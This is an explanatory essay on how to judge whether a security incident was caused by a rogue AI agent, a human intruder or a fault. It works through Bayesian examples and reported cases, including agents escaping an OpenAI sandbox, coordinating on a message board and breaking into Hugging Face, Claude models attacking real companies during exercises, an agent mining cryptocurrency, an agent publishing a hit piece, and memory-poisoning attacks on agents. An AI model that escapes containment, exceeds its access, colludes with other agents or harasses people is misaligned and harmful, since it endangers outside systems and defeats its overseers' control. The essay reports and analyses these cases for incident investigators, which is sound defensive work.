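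The easiest way to do the sum is to imagine the security firm's 1,000 alerts and keep only those that would show each clue.

| | Fault | Human intruder | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts at the start | 900 | 95 | 5 |
| Probability of the timing match | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Alerts that remain | 90 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Probability after clue one | 91% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Probability of the stolen logins | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
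| Alerts that remain | 0.09 | 2.375 | 1.35 |
| Probability after clue two | 2% | 62% | 35% |

The probability of rogue AI has risen from 0.5 per cent to 4.5 per cent and then to 35 per cent. A human intruder is still more likely, at 62 per cent.

The second clue, the stolen logins, is more typical of a human intruder than of an AI agent, yet it raised the probability of rogue AI almost eightfold. This is because it nearly ruled out a fault, which had been 91 per cent likely, and most of that probability shifted to the agent and the intruder. An investigator who compared the agent only with an intruder would have considered the stolen logins mild evidence against AI, and one who compared it only with a fault would have considered them overwhelming evidence for AI, with a likelihood ratio of 300.

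The explanations are better kept separate until the end, because combining them can make a clue's likelihood ratio depend on the order in which the clues are considered. If the engineer lumps faults and intruders together as "ordinary", the stolen logins have a likelihood ratio of about 6 when considered first and about 12 after the timing match, because the timing match lowers the proportion of intruders in the group.

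The 35 per cent figure also depends on some uncertain inputs. The 0.05 is based on the assumption that intruders have nothing to do with the manifest agent, but an intruder might work through it, for instance by planting instructions in a document that it reads. The timing would then nearly always match. If one intruder in six worked this way, the 0.05 would rise to 0.19 and the final probability of rogue AI would fall to 13 per cent. The engineer has no reason yet to think hijacking is that common, but the possibility is worth checking before anyone relies on the 35 per cent figure.

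### Clues that share a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each clue's probability is conditional on the clues already counted. Suppose the engineer notices that the server's processor was busy whenever the alerts went off. The agent's tool use kept it busy, so this clue repeats the timing match. If the engineer enters it as a third clue, with the same three probabilities as the first, the probability of rogue AI rises from 35 to 90 per cent. But once the engineer knows that the alerts coincide with the agent's activity, a busy processor is almost certain whatever caused the transfer, so the correct ratio is about 1 and the probability of rogue AI stays at 35 per cent.

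A simple check is to ask whether the second clue would be at all surprising to someone who already knew the cause and the first clue.

Mythos 5's reasons fail this check badly. Besides the CLAUDE.md file, its responses cited a profile that mentioned AI coding tools (83 per cent of responses) and code changes that the maintainer had opened and approved within about a minute (45 per cent). All three follow from the fact that the developer works with AI assistants, so they amount to one weak clue, although listing them separately makes the case look stronger.

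Other reasons on the list were circular. About a third of responses included the argument that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 21 per cent, the reason was that the project's subject seemed to fit the theme of the exercise. But Mythos 5 had found the project by searching GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words that matched the theme, so anything it found would have seemed to fit. The freight engineer runs the same risk when searching every log for events in the same minute as the transfer, since a big enough search will always find some.

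The German wiki where OpenAI's agents posted is a better example of how clues can add up. Before OpenAI acknowledged the episode, outside researchers had to work out whose agents they were. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. These names amount to little more than one clue, however many accounts there were, because agents can copy one another's names and a single prankster could have invented them all. But the activity also stopped abruptly after visits to the site linked to known OpenAI web addresses, and a prankster would have had no obvious reason to stop just then. Because the two clues support the same conclusion in different ways, together they are much stronger evidence than another hundred suggestive names would be.

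Treating clues one at a time can also hide a strong one. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a security company's analysis of the espionage campaign, points out that each step looked like routine security work. To Anthropic, the requests looked like somebody testing their own systems, and to a target they looked like the work of a busy internal engineer. Taken alone, each step has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The order of the steps reveals the campaign, as the scans spread, the intruder confirms particular weaknesses, and more and more data comes out in organised form. An investigator has to estimate how probable the whole sequence is under each explanation, because treating the steps as unrelated will miss this pattern.

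### When the log fits both explanations

Some logs contain nothing that would distinguish between the possible explanations of an incident, and a confident reading of such a log can be wrong every time. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Misattribution Gap*, a study of an attack on AI agents' shared memory.

In one study, a chain of three agents looked up company rules, analysed them and wrote reports, all drawing on one store of documents. The attacker needs only permission to upload a document that reads like ordinary company policy. The agents retrieve the document, treat it as authoritative and follow it by putting customer or patient identifiers in their reports, which the real rules forbid. A person caused the breach on purpose, so it has an ordinary explanation, even though it looks just like a model misbehaving.

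The researchers ran three attribution methods from earlier research on the logs of 64 cases in which a planted document had caused confirmed harm. Those methods had been right 53.5 per cent of the time on everyday agent failures.

| Method | Verdicts in 64 cases of poisoned memory |
|---|---|
| Log-counterfactual | 64 blamed the model |
| Log-correlation | 32 blamed the model, 32 the memory |
| Reading the agent's reasoning | 64 "ambiguous" |

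The test included no cases in which the model really was misaligned, so it can't provide a likelihood ratio for any of these verdicts, but it does set an upper limit. The first method blamed the model every time the memory was poisoned, and it can't blame the model more often than that when the model is at fault. The ratio for that verdict is therefore about 1 at best, so the verdict would not have helped a company tell whether the model was misaligned or its memory had been poisoned. When the second method blames the model, the ratio is at most about 2.

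Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that, for any series of logs from an agent with poisoned memory, a misaligned agent with clean memory could produce an identical series. But a likelihood ratio depends on how often each cause produces a given log, which the proof does not establish, so the logs could still be evidence for one cause over the other. In their data, 65 planted documents worked as intended, and in 59 of those cases the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. An investigator who read that reasoning could have asked where the document came from, but would have had to find the answer elsewhere because the store kept no record of who had uploaded what.

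An experiment can supply the missing evidence. The researchers removed documents from the store one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the chain after each removal until the breach stopped. Removing a document should end the behaviour if the document caused it, but not if the model is at fault, so the experiment can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same log. The method found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable scenarios. In the other three, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, because clinical vocabulary in its earlier reports prompted it to. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

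The freight company could similarly copy the server into an isolated network, give the agent the same manifests, and remove suspicious documents one by one. It would need to repeat each run several times, since an agent given the same task twice may not do the same thing.

Better records would spare companies some of this work. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to set out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the origin of any outside data, on whose behalf the agent took each action, and how much autonomy it had in practice during the incident, which may differ from what its designers intended. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it does not prescribe fields for tool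 calls, memory writes or delegation, and they warn that a slow compromise may outlast the six months.

### None of the above

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the explanations on the list. If the true cause isn't listed, the percentages will still add up to 100, and one of the wrong explanations will rank highest. Ahad and colleagues open with an imagined company in this position. The company blames its model for a privacy breach and retrains it, and the breach stops. It returns one reporting cycle later because the cause is in the document store, where nobody has looked.

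*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes another invented case, in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The paper lists five plausible causes: tampered training data, a corrupted entry in the assistant's document store, instructions hidden in something it read, a model update (which needs no attacker), and a weakness in the system that authorises its transactions. An investigator who considered only "hacker" and "rogue AI" would have to fit all five into those two categories, and would probably repair the wrong thing.

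A common precaution is to reserve some probability for an explanation not on the list. Suppose the freight engineer reserves 1 per cent and guesses that such an explanation would produce both clues one time in ten. The listed explanations would produce both only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so seeing both raises the reserve to 21 per cent, with the human intruder at 49 per cent and rogue AI at 28 per cent.

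The "one time in ten" is the weak point, because nobody can properly estimate how likely the evidence would be under an unspecified cause. The low 0.4 per cent does not prove that something is missing, since any sufficiently detailed set of facts is improbable under every explanation, including the true one. The reserve mainly serves as a reminder not to let any listed explanation get close to certainty. Its best use is to prompt a search for a concrete alternative when the evidence still fits the listed explanations poorly, for example when a repair that should have worked does not.

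Once the engineer thinks of such an alternative, it needs its own prior, based on how often that kind of thing happens. Its fit with the clues is a poor guide, because anyone who invents an explanation after seeing the clues will make it fit them. In the running example, the security firm traced all 1,000 of its alerts to listed causes, so the engineer leaves the reserve at zero and the estimate at 35 per cent.

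### Evidence in two places

Much of the evidence that could separate the engineer's 35 per cent from the 62 per cent may be on other people's computers. The company that hosts an agent's model has the instructions, the reasoning and the account, which the victim can't see. But *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that the host has no efficient way to find the session a victim is complaining about among the vast number running at once. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its tests. Nobody knew whose agents were involved until the two investigations connected.

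The paper proposes a way to join the two halves deliberately. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, in something the agent is about to read, then asks the vendor to search a narrow window of its logs for it. A session unrelated to the incident would almost never contain the string, so a match has an enormous likelihood ratio. In the paper's tests, exact strings worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. For operators who rewrite whatever their agents read, the paper suggests planting information the agent needs for its task, so that removing it would spoil the agent's work.

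The method works only if the agent is still active and the vendor cooperates, and it can't trace a model that runs entirely on the operator's own machines. A match identifies the account and the session, but doesn't by itself show whether the account's owner told the agent to attack. The instructions in that session may show this.

If the freight company's own agent is responsible, the company is better placed to investigate than most victims. It has what Dehghantanha and Homayoun would call "grey-box" access, which means it can read the agent's prompts and tool logs and rerun the parts it controls, but can't inspect the model. The developer has "white-box" access and can examine the model and its training data. A regulator may have only "black-box" access, so it would have to test the system from outside and accept less confidence in its conclusions. All three could investigate the same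 transfer competently and still report different probabilities, because they would have different evidence.

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. The text in the model's context when it acted may exist only during the run, and a vendor may update the model without notice, so that a later test examines a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can reach. For the engineer, that means saving the agent's current state before restarting anything.

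Vendors may not see all of an incident either. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the spies' use of Claude. Irregular warns that a more careful group could divide its work among several vendors so that each sees only a part that looks innocent. Each vendor could then honestly report a likelihood ratio near 1, even though their combined records would make the attack obvious.

Outside investigators mostly see what the vendor lets them see. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI for its study of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July 2026. The study did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. An investigator would want the records of those incidents to judge whether the July attack was isolated or part of a pattern.

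## Allowing for people and systems with an interest in the answer

So far, the freight company's probabilities assume that nobody arranged the evidence. Someone who gains from a wrong verdict may have planted a clue to mislead investigators. An attacker who knows whom investigators usually suspect can also exploit that without planting anything.

### How one suspect gives cover to the others

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically for cyberattacks between states. One defender faces several potential attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to strike, and it strikes if the gain outweighs the added risk of punishment. The defender sees only a noisy signal, which stands for all the available evidence, such as the systems attacked and the style of the code. The signal can indicate an attack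 that never happened, fail to indicate a real one, or point to the wrong attacker.

The defender uses Bayes' rule to work out β, the probability that a given suspect is guilty. Retaliating against a guilty suspect is worth y to the defender, where y is between 0 and 1, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1, which is a loss. Retaliation therefore pays when

β > 1 − y

If y is 0.25, for example, the defender needs to be more than 75 per cent sure.

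If one suspect becomes more aggressive, every alarm becomes slightly stronger evidence against that suspect and slightly weaker evidence against the others. The others then run less risk of punishment when they attack, so they attack more often too.

In the freight company's case, the engineer's two clues gave a 62 per cent probability of a human intruder and 35 per cent of rogue AI. If agents had gone rogue three times as often, so that the security firm's record contained 15 such cases instead of 5, the same clues would give 36 per cent for an intruder and 62 per cent for rogue AI. If the company calls the police only when an intruder is the more likely culprit, a real intruder would then avoid a police investigation because agents uninvolved in the break-in had gone rogue more often.

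This doesn't escalate without limit, because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. But the model implies that a defender can't safely concentrate on the usual suspects. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of retaliating against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

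Better detection can lead to more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, the defender misses a third of all attacks and must be 75 per cent sure who is guilty before it retaliates. It still retaliates often enough to limit one attacker to 80 per cent of its opportunities and the other to 50 per cent. The defender then learns to detect every attack by the first attacker, but the newly detected ones look like the work of the second. No signal now makes either suspect more than 67 per cent likely to be guilty, so the defender never retaliates, and both attack at every opportunity. A company could end up in a similar position if it buys monitoring that catches more intrusions but can't tell AI agents from people.

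### When it pays to blame someone

Even a victim who knows who was responsible may not say so. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model this as a "blame game". An attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim decides whether to blame the attacker publicly. Blame hurts some attackers, whom the model calls vulnerable, and has no effect on others. A victim who can't tell which kind it faces should blame the attacker if

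v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Here v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, g is the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the loss from blaming one that isn't, and n is the loss from saying nothing. With invented values of 4 for g, 6 for C and 1 for n, the victim should accuse the attacker when v is above 50 per cent. If public outcry raises the loss from silence to 4, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. The victim then has reason to make an accusation, on the same evidence, that it would otherwise have kept to itself.

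Silence is equally hard to interpret. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility in Syria, Syria probably knew who had done it, but it had no good way to respond and would have looked weak if it had accused Israel and then done nothing. A company that says nothing about its agent may likewise know exactly what the agent did.

### What changes when the suspect is an AI

Both models assume that suspects weigh possible gains against possible losses. Today's agents show little sign of doing this. The runs in which Claude broke into real systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found them weeks or months later, when there was no longer a running agent to punish. Instructions do have some effect, but it can fade quickly. When Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last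 thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. An agent like that is hard to deter with a threat of later punishment. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) shows that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate, but an agent would have to notice the signal and care about it.

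In the blame game, an attacker that blame can't hurt always attacks, however well the victim can attribute attacks. Threats are more likely to work on the people who can restrain the agent. Edwards and colleagues give an example from 2008, when Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable for rockets fired by Islamic Jihad. Hamas governed Gaza and could control the smaller group. Holding operators and developers responsible for their agents relies on the same reasoning.

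One suspect can give cover to others even if that suspect is an AI that doesn't respond to threats. Human intruders benefit from AI agents' bad reputation as long as the humans respond to incentives.

Some other assumptions fit AI poorly. Baliga and colleagues treat the attackers as separate, but a person can hijack an agent, and agents can leave each other instructions, as they did in the UK tests. The blame game leaves out victims who accuse someone they know to be innocent, a real temptation when the accused is software, which can't sue. In both models, the evidence comes from sources other than the suspects, but in AI cases much of it comes from the operator, the developer or the AI model.

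### Who gains from which verdict

A human intruder would usually be glad to see an AI blamed. In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker imitate the others, and find that it prefers to imitate suspects that are aggressive and easy to detect, identify and copy. They cite the American finding that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures. AI agents are becoming prime suspects too. Some of their habits, like the OpenAI-themed account names on the German wiki, are easy to copy, and become weaker evidence of an AI's involvement as more people learn about them.

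An operator who caused an incident deliberately can blame the AI to make it look like an accident or, at worst, carelessness. A developer often prefers to call an incident an "operational failure", because a test environment is easier to repair than a model that customers are already using. But a developer can also gain from a dramatic story, since a model that breaks into companies is evidently capable. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst jokingly paraphrased Anthropic's disclosure as a boast of being better than OpenAI.

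A developer's rivals and campaigners for limits on AI may prefer the explanation "rogue AI". Anthropic's July report stressed that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Claude had gone through a connection that was already open. The contrast was accurate, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Campaigners gain from alarming incidents, as does a state that is suing a developer. Security companies also have an interest in the answer. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, treats the Hugging Face break-in as mainly a failure of containment and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Sophos sells security products and so has an interest in this argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

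An AI system pursuing an aim that people would stop could also benefit if its actions were mistaken for a fault or the work of a human intruder. An ordinary-looking record is therefore weaker evidence against rogue AI if the system could have influenced it.

### An operator's word

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a small code change from an account that was evidently run by an AI agent. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh.

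The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a kind of social experiment. The agent was meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator claimed to have given it little guidance beyond replies of five to ten words, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. Shambaugh then gave his own odds in a post that the AI Incident Database republished as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

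| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval | 75% | 59 hours of continuous activity; research and writing too fast for a person; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and could have messaged the agent at any time |
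| A human pretended to be an AI | 5% | No such attack had happened before; people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

The record of activity on GitHub is the best evidence here, because the operator would have found it hard to fake. It counts strongly against a human pretending to be an AI. It is much less useful for judging whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent following orders could have left the same record.

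Much of the evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack comes from the operator. If a guilty operator would deny it nine times in ten, and an innocent one always would, the denial has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The operator also published the agent's "soul document", a file of instructions that included "Don't stand down", but Shambaugh acknowledges that it may be made up. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the original machine, so nobody can check the file against it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) had already objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. One of Shambaugh's arguments doesn't depend on the operator's honesty: there was little reason to expect the post to go viral, so a publicity stunt was a poor bet.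 His estimate of 75 per cent is reasonable, but it relies heavily on claims that outsiders can't verify.

Even if the operator's denial is true, it doesn't establish who wrote "Don't stand down" in the soul document. The document invited the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when the line first appeared. Shambaugh points out that the operator has an incentive to play down their own part. If nobody ordered the post, this was a rogue AI incident whoever wrote the line, but the operator bears more of the responsibility if they wrote it.

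### Anthropic's revised explanation

Anthropic's explanation of its four incidents changed between July and September 2026, though the actor attribution never did.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
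| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Considered the possibility, then decided that everything was simulated |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

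Anthropic published its account of the first three on 30 July 2026, six days after finding them. It called them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure because the prompts had arguably made it reasonable for the models to think that the systems they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic also took some comfort in the newest of the three models having stopped by itself.

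The main evidence for this account was the models' own written reasoning, and the conclusion suited the company that published it. Haste may explain the mistake just as well as self-interest, since Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. By August its language had begun to shift. TechSpot quotes it describing a "failure of operational security" but also conceding that its models were not "perfectly aligned". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said an in-depth analysis was under way.

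The September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned, citing biased reasoning and recklessness. To reach this judgement, the researchers ran experiments instead of relying on what the models had said. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results from its original run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1 per cent during the run.

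The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, much as before. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the text stated outright that the host was on the public internet. The July report's reassuring detail that the internal model had stopped also looked weaker, because when the researchers replayed that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about one time in twenty.

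Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while assembling material for METR, so preparing to share the evidence had already revealed a new incident.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. These findings favour the company, which is a good reason to have METR check them. Their agreement allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with it.

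Other parts of the assessment are more credible because they embarrass Anthropic, and a company protecting its product would be unlikely to invent them. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without those exercises, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls this a mistake. But Anthropic also supports a coordinated slowing of AI development and cites the incidents as a reason, so an alarming account could partly serve its interests.

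The new label, "misalignment", can also mislead. Lemieux and Abouzeid call it the developer's word because it keeps attention on the developer and its model, and away from the registries, platforms and victims whose safeguards also failed. The misconfigured connection was still part of the cause of the September incident.

### Discounting what interested people say

A statement from someone who stands to gain by making it is still evidence, but the motive makes them more likely to say it even if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

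Suppose a contractor who manages the freight company's passwords tells the engineer that the manifest agent must have sent the data. The contractor would say this 90 per cent of the time if it were true. Someone with nothing at stake might say it 5 per cent of the time if it were false, in which case the statement would raise the probability of rogue AI from 35 to 91 per cent. But if an intruder got in with a password that the contractor should have changed, the contractor has a strong reason to blame the agent. If the chance of a false accusation is therefore 60 per cent, the statement raises the probability only to 45 per cent. In the running example nobody has made such a claim, so the estimate stays at 35 per cent.

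It is better to look for evidence that would be hard to fake. Edwards and colleagues note that people can copy, alter, create or delete digital records, so a log on the freight company's server is only as reliable as whoever controlled it that night. The internet provider's record from the time is much harder to tamper with. Experiments that outsiders can repeat are useful for the same reason. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis.

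Some methods that look objective still depend on an interested party. The planted-string search that *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes, for example, works only if the vendor searches honestly, and the paper leaves dishonest vendors out of its scope. A vendor that wanted to avoid blame could report that it found nothing. The engineer should therefore give more weight to a match, which the vendor has little reason to invent, than to a report of no match.

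## What is lost when an AI-caused incident passes for an ordinary one

An investigator who wrongly settles on an ordinary explanation usually has no reason to look again, so these mistakes become public only when somebody corrects them. Uncorrected ones may last longer and do more harm. Two corrected cases, one at Alibaba and one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, are documented in enough detail for readers to follow each judgement.

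### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, is mostly about software for training agents, but a passage on training data describes an incident in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Something on the servers was probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as a conventional security incident and suspected either misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in.

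An intruder was a sensible first guess for anyone who set a prior from earlier cases. Trend Micro, a security company, had already described several criminal groups that hijacked Alibaba Cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency.

But the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the strange traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was using tools and running code. ROME's logs also showed that it had started the actions responsible without being asked to in its task prompts. In the most striking instance, it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have given somebody there a way around the firewall.

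The account is only a few paragraphs long and gives no dates, no count of episodes and no extracts from the logs. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Sceptical readers have suggested that an outsider planted instructions for the agent, that an employee was mining on the side, or that the team made the story up. The match with the training log is evidence against the employee explanation, unless the employee worked through the agent. Like the freight company's timing clue, it isn't evidence against planted instructions, which would have produced the same match.

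A statement on X, attributed to Alibaba, gave a milder account. It said that a model investigating abnormal processor use on a server had decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The statement said that monitoring caught this immediately and that it affected nothing outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model ran. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the violations recur, the team first misdiagnoses them, and the agent connects to an external address. Other readers noticed that the passage is part of the team's description of how it generated training examples, so the model responsible may have been a different one that was producing examples for ROME.

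Most of these objections concern which model acted, why, and how serious the incident was. Even in the statement on X, a model started the mining without being asked. An undirected agent therefore remains the most likely explanation, though this relies on one team's account. Why the agent started mining is much less certain. Some readers concluded that it was trying to get money to help it finish its task, but the team reports no such reasoning and only calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training.

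### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The other case began two months before anyone outside OpenAI was affected. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trained and tested agents in sandboxes meant to have little or no internet access, but agents could install software from a shared internal store. On 8 May 2026, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get out of its sandbox through the store and failed, but it saved a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own.

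| 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and let testing resume |
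| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 16–20 July | Took control of a cluster in OpenAI's own cloud | Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown AI agents, and four days later the two companies made the connection |

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. Although responders had correctly identified the agents as the source, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The agents had held administrator control of the store since the previous evening, but responders seem not to have discovered this until July.

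OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to scan networks, so the alert seemed to be explained once it was traced to the test. The decision looks poor in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. Judging the decision fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, a number OpenAI's report doesn't give.

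Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' access, closed the flaw and reported it to the store's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. Testing resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight, agents were back on the internet, and by the end of the next day they had a new message board.

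An outside review by METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents then sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack started on 11 July with login details that Hugging Face users had left public. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. OpenAI had not noticed the attack by then, so luck may have limited the damage.

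When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it recognised the work of autonomous agents but considered only two kinds of model that the attacker might have used. These were a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safety rules, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without such rules. Both possibilities imply that a person was behind the attack, and Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. The Decoder reports that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. One reader commented under the announcement that everyone would now wonder how the attackers were doing this with open weights or altered prompts.

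OpenAI didn't suspect itself either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym. The responders found login details for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the logins because its attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

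The matching login details alone would not have settled the question, because some of the details the agents used had been publicly exposed, so a criminal could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's internal store and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to have left all these traces.

### Three different mistakes

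The Alibaba team at first wrongly suspected a configuration error or an intruder, and corrected the mistake by comparing two records it already had. Any organisation that runs agents can make this comparison routine by checking what its agents were doing at the time of each serious alert before it closes the case.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders identified the cause correctly but underestimated how serious it was. They already knew who was scanning the network, so they needed a rule about what to do next, not more evidence about the source. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for the most severe alerts. Under it, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have stopped the test if it had applied to the June alert, because the responders had established that the alert was genuine.

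OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but a simpler tool alerted the company two weeks before the break-in, and the people who responded decided that the test could continue. Better monitors would help little if staff responded to their alerts in the same way.

Hugging Face's investigators mistakenly left the true explanation, a group of agents attacking without authorisation, off their list. No amount of evidence about the attacker's skill and speed would have brought them closer to the answer, because they were choosing only between two kinds of model that a criminal might use. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of its kind, so past cases gave them no reason to expect it.

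One clue, however, was that the agents had taken private files belonging to CyberGym, a hacking benchmark similar to ExploitGym, which suggested an interest in the test itself. Hugging Face may not have understood this by 16 July. But if "somebody's test has escaped" had been on the list of possible explanations, the natural next step would have been to ask the few companies that run such tests on a large scale whether the agents were theirs. This would have taken only a handful of emails, and it might have led OpenAI to check its own systems before 19 July, when the agents took control of part of its cloud.

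### Continued access

The most immediate consequence of missing an AI-caused incident is that the agent keeps running with whatever access it has. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, 23 days after it had traced the first alert to the test. In between, agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to The Decoder, compromised login details on four other platforms. Shorter delays matter too. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that OpenAI relied on to detect them.

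The decision on 27 June does not account for all of this damage. OpenAI interrupted its testing a week later, but the agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. A pause in June that led only to the same repair would probably only have delayed the break-in.

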